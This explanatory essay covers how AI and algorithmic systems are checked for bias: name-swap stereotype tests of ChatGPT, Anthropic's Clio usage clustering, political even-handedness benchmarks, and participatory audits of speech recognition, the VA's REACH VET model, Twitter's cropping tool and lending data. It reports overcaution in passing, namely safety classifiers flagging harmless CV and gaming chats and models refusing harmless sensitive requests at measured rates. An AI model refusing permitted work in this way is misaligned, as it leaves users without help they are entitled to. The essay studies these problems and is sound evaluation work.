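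Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers in pairs. It rated whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers had it grade each pair twice, with the order swapped, and did not show it which name had received which answer. In earlier trials they had included that information, and GPT-4o labeled almost any difference harmful. It often did the same when they switched the names, which is a contradiction.

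Because answers vary at random, some pairs will look stereotyped by accident. The study therefore subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

One request in the study was about projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the assistant suggests teaching projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. A random pair of one woman and one man fits the stereotype 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and reverses it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the net rate is 20%, the same as the gap between 60% and 40%. If both groups got teaching projects half the time, each kind of pair would occur 25% of the time and the net rate would be zero.

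In a random sample of chats, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when it was asked to write a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Breaking results down by task, like breaking them down by group, can reveal problems that the overall rate hides. If stories make up 2% of chats, a 2% rate of stereotypes in stories adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate.

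The study found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy or clarity. Racial stereotypes were generally less common than gender stereotypes. An exception was restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found roughly 3 to 12 times less gender stereotyping afterwards. A provider that changes this stage could therefore lose much of the improvement. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini the user's name in two ways. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when the user had typed it into a settings box. The settings box came with an instruction to ignore the profile unless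 it was relevant, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a change to the product around a model can widen a disparity even if the model stays the same.

This offline test used real requests, but the names and answers were not real, so it did not monitor what users actually received. OpenAI can repeat the test for each new model, and according to the paper, the company added internal evaluations as a result of the work.

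### What names can't show

Swapping names isolates the effect of the name by holding the rest of the message constant, but this removes most of the ways an assistant might recognise a user's background. People from different groups write differently and ask about different things. If an assistant gives worse answers to messages in imperfect English, replaying such a message under the names Emily and Lakisha produces two equally poor answers, and the test shows no gap.

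Eloundou and colleagues cite some evidence of this problem, a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara that found GPT-4 less accurate for users with weaker English or less education. The study put a short description of an invented user before multiple-choice questions, so it too used synthetic prompts. These questions have correct answers, so a fall in accuracy is much easier to detect than a fall in the quality of advice.

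The same approach could test for bias related to dialect or disability. A researcher could write one request in two dialects, or add "I use a wheelchair" to the user's profile, and compare the answers. Eloundou and colleagues published the wording that surrounds a ChatGPT profile so that outsiders could test features such as age, religion or disability. Their own experiments covered two genders and four racial groups, with names drawn largely from US sources. The experiments also stored only the user's name. An assistant's memory can hold many other details, which could affect far more of its answers.

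### Can a model grade the differences?

No team could read hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers, so the results depend on the grader. To check the grader, the researchers asked a diverse group of paid raters to judge answers to requests from public datasets, including 50 pairs for gender stereotypes. They measured the correlation between the grader's ratings and the human average, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line.

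| What was judged | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

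The right-hand column is less reliable, because many ratings were close to zero and could easily have fallen on either side of it. The grader is still clearly better on gender than on race. The low rate of stereotypes it found for Hispanic names is weak reassurance, because its ratings for those names have so little to do with what people perceive. One version of Meta's Llama reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice as high as GPT-4o's, although Eloundou and colleagues conclude that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially better. Their conclusion does hold for gender. A provider would do well to choose a grader separately for each group it wants to check.

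The grader can also give a confident rating where people are divided. In one example, a user asked for help with the sentence "I are to finish this". The grader picked one of two corrections as using simpler language with 100% confidence, while the human raters slightly preferred the other.

This matters for another part of the study, in which the grader looked for any consistent difference between answers, harmful or not. It rated the answer to the woman's name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. With 100,000 requests, even this small gap is statistically significant, but people might not notice it. The researchers present these findings as a proof of concept.

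### Summarising live conversations

A name test can find only the differences it was designed to look for, whereas Anthropic's Clio starts from what users do (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation and records features such as its language and length. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters. Finally, a model titles and describes each cluster, and sorts the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

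Staff see descriptions of clusters and don't need to read individual chats. The model that writes the summaries is told to leave out private details, the system discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. The system costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. On 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, it recovered the right categories 94% of the time.

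Clio runs on live traffic, so it can reveal uses that nobody planned for. In a million conversations, it found people using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to interpret dreams, model traffic flow and run Dungeons & Dragons games. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after it released a model that could operate a computer.

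The result most relevant to unequal treatment concerns safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break Anthropic's rules. For each cluster of conversations, the researchers compared the rate of flagging with Claude's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible errors.

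| Kind of conversation | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Help with CVs and job applications | flagged too often |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | flagged too often |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | flagged too often |
| Choosing a profile picture | flagged too often |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | flagged too rarely |

The researchers suspect that CVs trigger the classifiers because they contain a lot of personal information, as attempts to track someone typically do. A job seeker is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone asking for a recipe. All the examples of flagging too often or too rarely are kinds of use rather than whole languages, and the translation problem concerns a task that can involve any language. The researchers also treat Claude's judgement as correct, so their comparison would not reveal errors that Claude shares with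 the classifiers.

Clio groups conversations by subject and doesn't record who the users are, so it can show that the classifiers misjudge CVs but not whether they misjudge some groups' CVs more than others. Language is the closest thing to a user group that it records. Clio can already show the share of refusals in each cluster, so Anthropic could compare refusals between languages within a single task. Suppose Claude refuses 1% of requests for help with a CV in English and 4% in Spanish. By the sample size formula used earlier for error rates, about 420 chats in each language would be enough to detect this gap reliably. Comparing within one task makes it less likely, though still possible, that the gap comes from differences in what people ask about.

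Clio's privacy rules make small groups harder to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, gives a minimum cluster size of 50 chats as an example. If one conversation in 50,000 is about a rare disability, a million conversations contain only 20 such conversations, and the system drops the cluster. Anthropic switches this rule off for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. It could in principle do the same to check for bias, but it would then be looking closely at the people whose privacy is easiest to violate. Clio may also misread slang when it summarises chats, so its summaries may be less accurate for users who write in dialect.

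### Political even-handedness

By late 2025, both companies had published tests of whether their assistants respond equally helpfully and fairly to people with different political views.

Anthropic tests for political bias by sending a model pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same subject, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for one defending Republican healthcare policy (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. All the prompts are synthetic, and each conversation ends after one answer.

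| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that mention opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The first two columns measure different ideas of fairness. A model that writes an equally forceful one-sided essay for each party treats users equally, even though each user hears only one side. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them. Anthropic had also found that these instructions can appreciably change the scores.

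Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with its grades for even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This makes it unlikely that Claude favoured itself, but two models trained on similar text could miss the same problems. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

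OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for which the company wrote about 500 questions, five per topic, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Neutral questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI reported that bias scores for its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for their predecessors.

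OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This is the only published political result that comes from monitoring. Because most chats have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. It could be nearly 1% if 1% of all responses are political, or nearly 10% if only 0.1% are. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rare slanted questions are, but its post doesn't include the rate among political chats, which would be far more informative.

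Outside tests have given less consistent results. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions designed by researchers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini presented both sides in over 90% of its answers. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a test of six models on 107 Swedish political issues, with about 148,000 generated texts. In that test, GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

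Both outside tests used synthetic prompts. Their results for GPT conflict, possibly because American and Swedish questions differ, because one test counted arguments and the other compared texts with party positions, or because the model versions were not the same. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted. A provider can therefore usually find a respectable test on which its model does well, just as an organisation can usually find a fairness measure on which its loan model does well.

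Asking users to judge bias avoids the problem of one model grading another. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. Users' judgments measure how biased an assistant seems, which depends on their politics as well as on the answers. That may be the right measure for a company that wants users of all parties to trust its product.

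None of these scores covers every way an assistant can mislead a voter. For example, an answer can be balanced in tone but rely on a party's publicity. OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems choose the sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit of the sources chatbots cite by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

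### Bias tests in system cards

Developers now publish many of their test results in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model. The bias section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) consists of the paired political test, a set of election integrity tests, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). One BBQ question describes an Asian man who was caught with heroin and a Black man who was there as a drug counsellor, and asks who uses drugs. Unlike most chats, the question has a correct answer. But BBQ concerns people described in a text, so a model could pass it and still give worse help to a Black or disabled user.

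All three tests use prepared questions and take place before release. Repeating them for each model lets developers compare one release with the next, which is an improvement on a single audit. The tests can still miss changes between releases, because Anthropic regularly updates the system prompt on its own website and outside businesses can give Claude very different instructions. Such instructions can affect how the model behaves. Elsewhere in the card, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them with the website's prompt.

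That 0.34% is an average over seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. If the languages were weighted equally and all the wrongful refusals were in one of them, that language's rate would be about 2.4%. The card states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Publishing the refusal rate for each language would take one more table and give speakers of those languages a figure they could act on.

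### Only the provider sees the traffic

Anyone can send test prompts to an assistant, but only the provider can measure how it treats its real users. OpenAI can't share the private requests behind its name study, so nobody else can reproduce the results exactly. Readers also have to trust OpenAI's figure of 0.01% for political bias. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for its political test, so outsiders can rerun it on any model, but they can't do the same with Clio's live data. However, a developer can train a model to do well on a published test.

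Companies have reasons to be selective about what they release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that usage data can help competitors, which discourages companies from publishing it even when the public would benefit. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies faced new US government purchasing rules and accusations of bias that could become business risks. These political pressures give them a commercial reason to publish scores for political neutrality. A company that finds its assistant serves people with weak English badly faces no comparable pressure to publish the result, and the people affected are unlikely to discover it on their own.

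## Who should be brought in, and with what power?

A provider that finds its chat assistant works badly for people with weak English has good reason to talk to them. Likewise, a lender that finds its model makes more errors for a particular group of applicants has good reason to talk to that group. The lender's figures show which applicants the model treats differently, but often not why, and they aren't enough to decide which remedy would be fair.

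### From a signal to the people behind it

Suppose a lender's model rejects people who recently changed their surname far more often than other applicants with similar finances. Nobody represents this group, which includes newly married women, divorced people, transgender people and immigrants who simplified a name. The cause may differ among them. Perhaps a credit agency still holds some applicants' history under the old name, so the model receives an empty record. An applicant who has had the same problem with a phone company could explain it in two minutes, while an analyst with only the lender's data might take months to guess it.

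The lender can invite a random sample of the group to talk about their applications, including some people it approved, who may have found a way round the problem. If one cause lies behind a share q of the refusals, the chance that n randomly chosen refused applicants include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the lender interviews 10 refused applicants, it has an 89% chance of including at least one affected by a problem that causes 20% of refusals, but only a 40% chance if the problem causes 5%. With 30 interviews, the second figure rises to 79%. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to accept the invitation, but people who distrust lenders are probably less likely to accept.

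If the lender inferred the group from names and addresses, an invitation addressed to "our Black customers", for example, would reveal that guess and would sometimes be wrong. It is better to invite a wider sample and let people say which groups they belong to.

Established organisations know things that a sample of individuals may not, such as how a problem has developed over years, but they tend to hear most from their members. For a group that has only just become visible, the best available organisation may be one that works with a related group. No single person or body can speak for everyone who changed their surname, so the lender should ask more than one organisation and record where they disagree.

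Some affected people never appear in the records. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that work on participation often focuses more on how to involve people than on whom to involve, and it examines people with an indirect relationship to a system. For a loan model, these include the children of a refused applicant, the relative who guarantees a loan, and people who never applied because the lender had refused their neighbours. One way to find them is to trace each output to the decision it affects and ask whose money, time, health or liberty changes. The IEEE 7003 standard also covers identifying stakeholders.

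An organisation should repeat the exercise when a monitor or complaint database flags a new group, when the system moves to a new place or purpose, and when the provider changes the model. It should also set a fixed date for repeating it, because people who have given up on a service no longer show up in monitoring data or complaints.

### Four degrees of involvement

Once the organisation knows whom to involve, it has to decide how much influence to give them. The table uses the earlier example of applicants who changed their surname.

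| Degree | What the lender does | What the applicants can change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | tells refused applicants that a model took part, and publishes the disparity | their own cases, by appealing |
| Consulting | asks applicants what went wrong, then decides alone | what the lender knows about the cause |
| Designing together | works out with applicants which records the model should use and how to measure improvement | the data, the model and the measure |
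| Sharing the decision | gives a panel of applicants a binding vote on whether to keep using the model meanwhile | whether the lender uses the model at all |

The idea of ranking participation by power comes from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" for city planning. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adapts the ladder to AI and places many supposedly participatory projects on the middle rungs, where people give feedback but have no power over the decision. Its examples are user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), on AI rules in a university design course, cites research by Delgado and colleagues that also found that many projects were only consultative.

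Informing people can mean little more than publishing documents. At a hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a member asked how the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tells veterans about AI that they don't deal with directly, such as systems used in benefits decisions. Its chief AI officer said the department relies on publishing its AI strategy and an inventory of uses, which listed 227 in 2024. A veteran would have to know the inventory exists, find the right entry and work out that it applied to them.

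The right degree of participation depends on the question. For a factual question, such as why certain files arrive incomplete, consulting people is usually enough, and asking them to spend a year on a panel wastes their time. Sharing the decision matters more when the question is who should bear the remaining errors, because the lender's analysts have no special expertise in that and don't face the consequences.

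### Recordings from people with atypical speech

Speech recognition lacked data that only people with dysarthria could supply. Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, for instance after a stroke. IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible* reports that in 2023 public collections of dysarthric speech contained about 1,000 hours, less than 1/32 of the amount available for typical speech. The best systems got as few as 1.4% of words wrong for typical speakers and about 18% for speakers with dysarthria.

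The disparity had been growing while recognition improved for everyone. According to *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024), error rates over fifteen years fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and a factor of five for other speech, so the ratio between the two grew by about two thirds.

The Speech Accessibility Project collects the missing speech recordings and shares them with companies and researchers. The University of Illinois runs the project with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began with people who have Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or speech disabilities after a stroke. By the end of September 2025, about 2,000 people had contributed. According to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025), the largest earlier database included 16 people with cerebral palsy.

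The usual measure of success is the word error rate:

WER = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) ÷ words spoken

The Speech Accessibility Project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024) describes an early test in which researchers trained a system on 151 hours of recordings from 190 people. The project later opened its data to contests. Its *SAPC2 website* gives the result of the first contest, which compared entries with Whisper, a public speech recogniser from OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports an entry to the second contest, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

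| Test | Comparison system | System trained on the project's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| People with Parkinson's disease, word errors | 36.3% | 23.69% |
| First contest, several disabilities, word errors | 17.82% | 8.11% |
| Second contest, character errors | 15.26% | 7.81% |

The rows use different speakers and measures, so they don't form a trend, but the reduction in each is large. If word errors were independent, a ten-word command would be transcribed correctly about 14% of the time at the first contest's starting error rate, 43% at the winning rate, and 87% at the 1.4% rate reported for typical speech. Errors are actually concentrated among people with more severe impairments, so some speakers will do much worse than 43%.

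Microsoft also reported that speech recognition in its Azure product became 18% to 60% more accurate, depending on the speaker's disability. That range doesn't show which group still has the worst service, because that also depends on each group's starting error rate.

According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, disability organisations help to identify needs, recruit people, review the consent process and suggest improvements. This gives them more power than being consulted about a finished product, but the companies decide which products to improve and when. *ONION* (2025) summarises research that distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and giving recordings is mostly the first. That work is still valuable, because debate about fairness could not have replaced recordings in teaching a recogniser to understand someone with Parkinson's disease.

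Recruitment also determines who benefits. The project says it can't recruit people from Texas, Washington or its home state of Illinois because of those states' privacy laws. It plans to add adults who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing, two groups that a test on the original five conditions would have missed.

Recordings made for a project may differ from what people say in daily life. Huber and Kernahan (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, built a speech recogniser for a single speaker, who first read texts aloud and later corrected its mistakes in a mobile app. The person affected by the errors was therefore also the one reporting them. A version trained on 22.5 hours of data got 10.7% of words wrong on the read texts and 16.1% on the corrected phrases. Training on all the data, about 92 hours of reading and 8.8 hours of corrections, lowered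 these rates to 9.7% and 7.8%. The much larger gain on everyday phrases suggests that the corrections mattered more than the extra reading, though both changed at once.

### Women in the veterans' suicide-risk model

REACH VET is a VA programme that scans patients' health records every month and lists the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide, about 6,700 people. Coordinators then ask clinicians to review these patients' care and contact them. The programme started in 2017 with a model that used 61 variables. Patients on the list get help, so the harm to watch for is a false negative, where a person at risk is left off.

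In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans warned that the model used male veterans as its baseline, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). The model left out violence by a partner. It also left out military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service, which one in three women and one in 50 men report to VA clinicians. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, followed with an investigation in May. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), which carried that investigation, reports that the model gave extra weight to men who were divorced or widowed but to no group of women.

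The VA answered that it had considered military sexual trauma and found it was not among the strongest predictors. This is plausible, and it shows how a neutral procedure can neglect a group. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, explains that the VA cut an earlier list of 381 variables using penalised regression, which keeps a variable only if it improves prediction across all patients by more than a set penalty. Women were roughly 9% of the people the VA served, and their suicide rate is lower than men's, so a variable that strongly predicted suicide among women could still be dropped.

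A handout by DAV (Disabled American Veterans) reports that among women in VA care, the suicide rate in 2023 was 45.3% higher for those who reported such trauma than for those who didn't. That difference is real, but it makes the trauma a modest predictor for a list that includes only one patient in a thousand. The records also understate how common the trauma is, because many women don't tell their clinician. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) cites anonymous surveys in which the share affected may exceed two in three.

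The missing variable, which critics had raised on behalf of women, is also relevant to men. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of 5.06 million VA patients aged 50 or older, of whom 6.1% were women. Screening had identified military sexual trauma in 15.7% of the women and 1.3% of the men, or about 48,000 women and 62,000 men. In both sexes, the estimated share who would attempt suicide by the age of 90 was about three times as high among those affected as among other patients.

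None of this proves that the original model missed women more often than men. Its other variables, such as recent emergency visits and diagnoses of depression, could have picked up many of the same women. Settling the question would have required the false negative rate for each sex, but the VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on flagged veterans, saying it would release them only in response to a freedom of information request.

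Outside pressure changed the VA's model faster than any internal review had. In September 2024 a senator introduced a bill to make the VA add risk factors weighted for women. By April 2025 the VA was telling the Senate that it had already updated the model and needed no such law (O'Toole, 2025, in *Statement of Thomas O'Toole, M.D*). It put version 2.0 into use that June. In the same testimony, the VA opposed a requirement to hold listening sessions with women veterans about its suicide-prevention messages, saying that existing law already provides for focus groups. Women's advocates got the model changed but did not gain a standing role in its next revision.

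Version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The results are in *BMJ Mental Health*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, describes a 650-predictor model that the researchers developed on the records of more than 7 million veterans. The summary reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups", but gives no figures for women. The records run from 2016 to 2019, before the 24% rise in women veterans' suicide rate between 2020 and 2021 that critics had cited. Only monitoring since June 2025 could show whether the new version reaches more of the women at risk.

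Adding variables may also matter less than whose records a model learns from. Veterans who have been through the criminal courts have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* found that retraining the original model on this group's records helped more than adding variables about their legal troubles. The gain was small, at about five more patients correctly identified each month, and prediction improved for suicide attempts but not for deaths.

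Even a perfect revision would leave a value judgement about whether the programme should try to find as many future deaths as possible or to miss women and men equally often. The list has a fixed length, so each woman added to it displaces someone else, usually a man. Statisticians can work out the consequences of each option, but they have no better claim than veterans to decide between them. The stakes are limited, because the flagged 0.1% account for only 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients, according to a designer of the original model quoted in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). McCarthy reports that the programme reduced recorded suicide attempts but had no significant effect on deaths.

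### User-led audits and bias bounties

In both cases so far, an organisation stood between the affected people and the developers, but users can also test a system themselves. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the platform's automatic cropping tool seemed to favour white faces in photo previews. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how they posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, then swapped the positions. The preview showed McConnell either way. Swapping the positions was a sound experimental control, and the test required no access to the code.

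Twitter apologised, ran its own analysis and stopped using the tool for previews in 2021. The company's paper, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), identifies one cause in the design. The tool centred the crop on the single point that it predicted people would look at most, so if it scored one face at 0.51 and another at 0.50, it showed the first every time. The paper also concludes that fairness metrics alone couldn't capture the harm. A crop that centres on a woman's body can demean her even if the tool does the same to men equally often.

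Twitter then held the first known bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding bias, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rules. Entrants received the model and its code, and had one week to show a harm that Twitter's own paper had not covered. Four judges scored each entry by type of harm, then applied multipliers for factors such as severity, likelihood and the number of people affected. The prizes totaled $7,000, half of it for first place. Entries covered many biases beyond race and gender, and some came from people without expertise in machine learning.

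The scoring was poorly suited to finding neglected groups. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, pointed out that giving more points for harms that affect more people discourages participants from looking for harm to small groups, such as transgender people. A contest could instead reward the severity of harm per person, or set aside a prize for groups that existing tests omit. The League also noted that the users who first reported the problem got no reward, and that the contest carried little risk for Twitter, which had already published the tool's faults and partly withdrawn it.

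Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes up to late 2024, all run by US organisations as contests with a deadline. Where the prize money was public, it ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 per contest. The contests lasted between one week and two months, which makes them closer to audits than to monitoring. Twitter held one contest and never repeated it. Its entrants had to submit code, and Kucenko and colleagues recommend lower technical requirements so that people who can't program can take part.

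Ordinary users can find problems that experts miss. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes several cases, including business owners who suspected bias in Yelp's treatment of advertisers and guests who questioned hotel scores on Booking.com. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites evidence that users quickly detect serious problems that expert audits overlooked, and *WeAudit* (2025) makes the same point about text-to-image generators. This is probably because users know what a normal result looks like in their own setting, as when a Sikh wedding photographer sees at once what is wrong with a generated picture of a Sikh wedding.

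This evidence comes mostly from successful audits, because user audits that find nothing or are mistaken rarely become case studies. It shows that users can find what experts miss, but not how often they do. User reports also get uneven attention. Users raised a possible gender bias in the same Twitter tool in January 2019, over a year before the race tests, and few people took it up.

Generative systems are harder to audit. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) argues that no fixed group of people can cover everything a user might type, and that inventing harmful requests is a heavier burden than reviewing results. The paper proposes sharing the work between people and AI, with software that combines many individual audits for the developers. That could spare people some unpleasant work, but letting the software decide which reports to pass on would be a mistake, since an unusual report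 from one person may be the first sign of a neglected group.

### Taking part without power

The main criticism of participation is that it can lend approval to a decision an organisation has already made, which researchers call "participation washing". *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists several versions of this criticism, including that participation "could simply mask uneven power relations" and make it easier to extract value from people. For example, a company might invite ten community representatives to two workshops, thank them in a report and launch the product as planned. The representatives may be worse off than if they had not taken part, because their names would now count as evidence of consent.

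Defenders can fairly answer that weak participation sometimes changes things. Advice from an affected group may reveal a fault that the organisation is glad to fix, as with speech recognition. But this works best when both sides want the same outcome. When a remedy costs money or delays a launch, advice needs backing, and critics and reformers have proposed four kinds.

Paying participants is the simplest step. Finding faults is work, and paying for it lets people take part who can't afford to give up a day's work elsewhere. Paying for their time is better than offering prizes for results, because most contest entrants earn nothing. People can be reluctant to criticise an organisation that pays them, so a third party might choose and pay the participants.

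Access to data lets participants check what the organisation tells them. Without error rates for women, veterans' groups could show that the model lacked certain variables, but they could not show whom it missed. Where the data are private, an independent monitor can examine them. Civil-rights groups helped to secure such a monitor at a US consumer lender.

An organisation that must publish a response has to list each recommendation, say whether it accepts it, and give reasons and a date. It can still refuse, but it can't claim support that it didn't receive. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare clients advised the city to stop its fraud model, and the city did not follow the advice at first.

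The strongest power is a right to stop the system. *The urban right to AI* calls for audit rights, a means of contesting decisions, and "pause triggers", conditions under which a system has to halt. One objection is that halting a system can do harm. If a panel suspended REACH VET because it neglected women, thousands of veterans a month, including women, would lose a review of their care. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that communities should have real power over AI but accepts that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as medicine. The objection is much weaker for a system that imposes burdens. When a city suspends a model that selects people for investigation, caseworkers can go back to choosing cases themselves, although their choices may also be biased.

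An agreement should therefore specify what replaces the system during a pause, and for how long. It should also avoid making statistical significance the only trigger, because tests are slow for small groups. A panel that can order a temporary pause after reading a handful of similar, well-documented cases could protect such a group months earlier, though some pauses would prove unnecessary.

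## How do a model's own decisions distort its data?

A panel that can pause a system still depends on performance figures that the system's own decisions help to produce. A lender sees repayments only from the people its model approves. Policing software determines where officers look for crime, and a poor speech recogniser drives away the people whose recordings would reveal its errors. The next model is trained on these records, so it can repeat or worsen an error even when everyone records the data honestly.

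### The outcomes nobody sees

Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation sees only for some people because of an earlier decision. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the loan platform Lending Club made 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications. 8,644 of the borrowers (16%) defaulted, but nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for all applications could be anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

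An analyst can narrow that range by comparing rejected applicants with similar people who got a loan. But nearly half of the applications came from people with credit scores below 660, the platform's minimum. None of those applications led to a loan, so there was nobody similar to compare these applicants with.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial audits. Amsterdam's welfare model also learned from past investigations, which cover only the people officials chose to investigate.

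Missing outcomes can hide a disparity completely. In the earlier lending example, the model approved 700 of the 800 reliable applicants in group A (87.5%) and 400 of the 600 in group B (66.7%). A lender that knows only its borrowers' outcomes will count 700 reliable people in A and 400 in B, all of them approved, and calculate an approval rate of 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that this gap in approval rates between reliable applicants is always zero when the lender measures it only among accepted people.

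Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions introduces another bias. The error in each group's estimated repayment rate equals the share of applicants refused multiplied by the average prediction error among them. In the example, 40% of the refused applicants in both groups would have repaid. Suppose the lender's software predicts 30% for both. The lender refused 25% of group A, so its estimate for A is 2.5 points too low. It refused 50% of group B, so its estimate for B is 5 points too low. The gap in repayment rates therefore appears to be 22.5 points instead of 20, even though the prediction error is the same for refused applicants in both groups.

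The distortion may be smaller on real data, but it still affects how models compare. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresented their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. In the consumer lending data used by *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans. The paper generated artificial outcomes for all applicants to test models on the full set. A model that also used estimates for refused applicants ranked risk better than every model trained only on borrowers, and only one of the borrower-only models had a smaller disparity.

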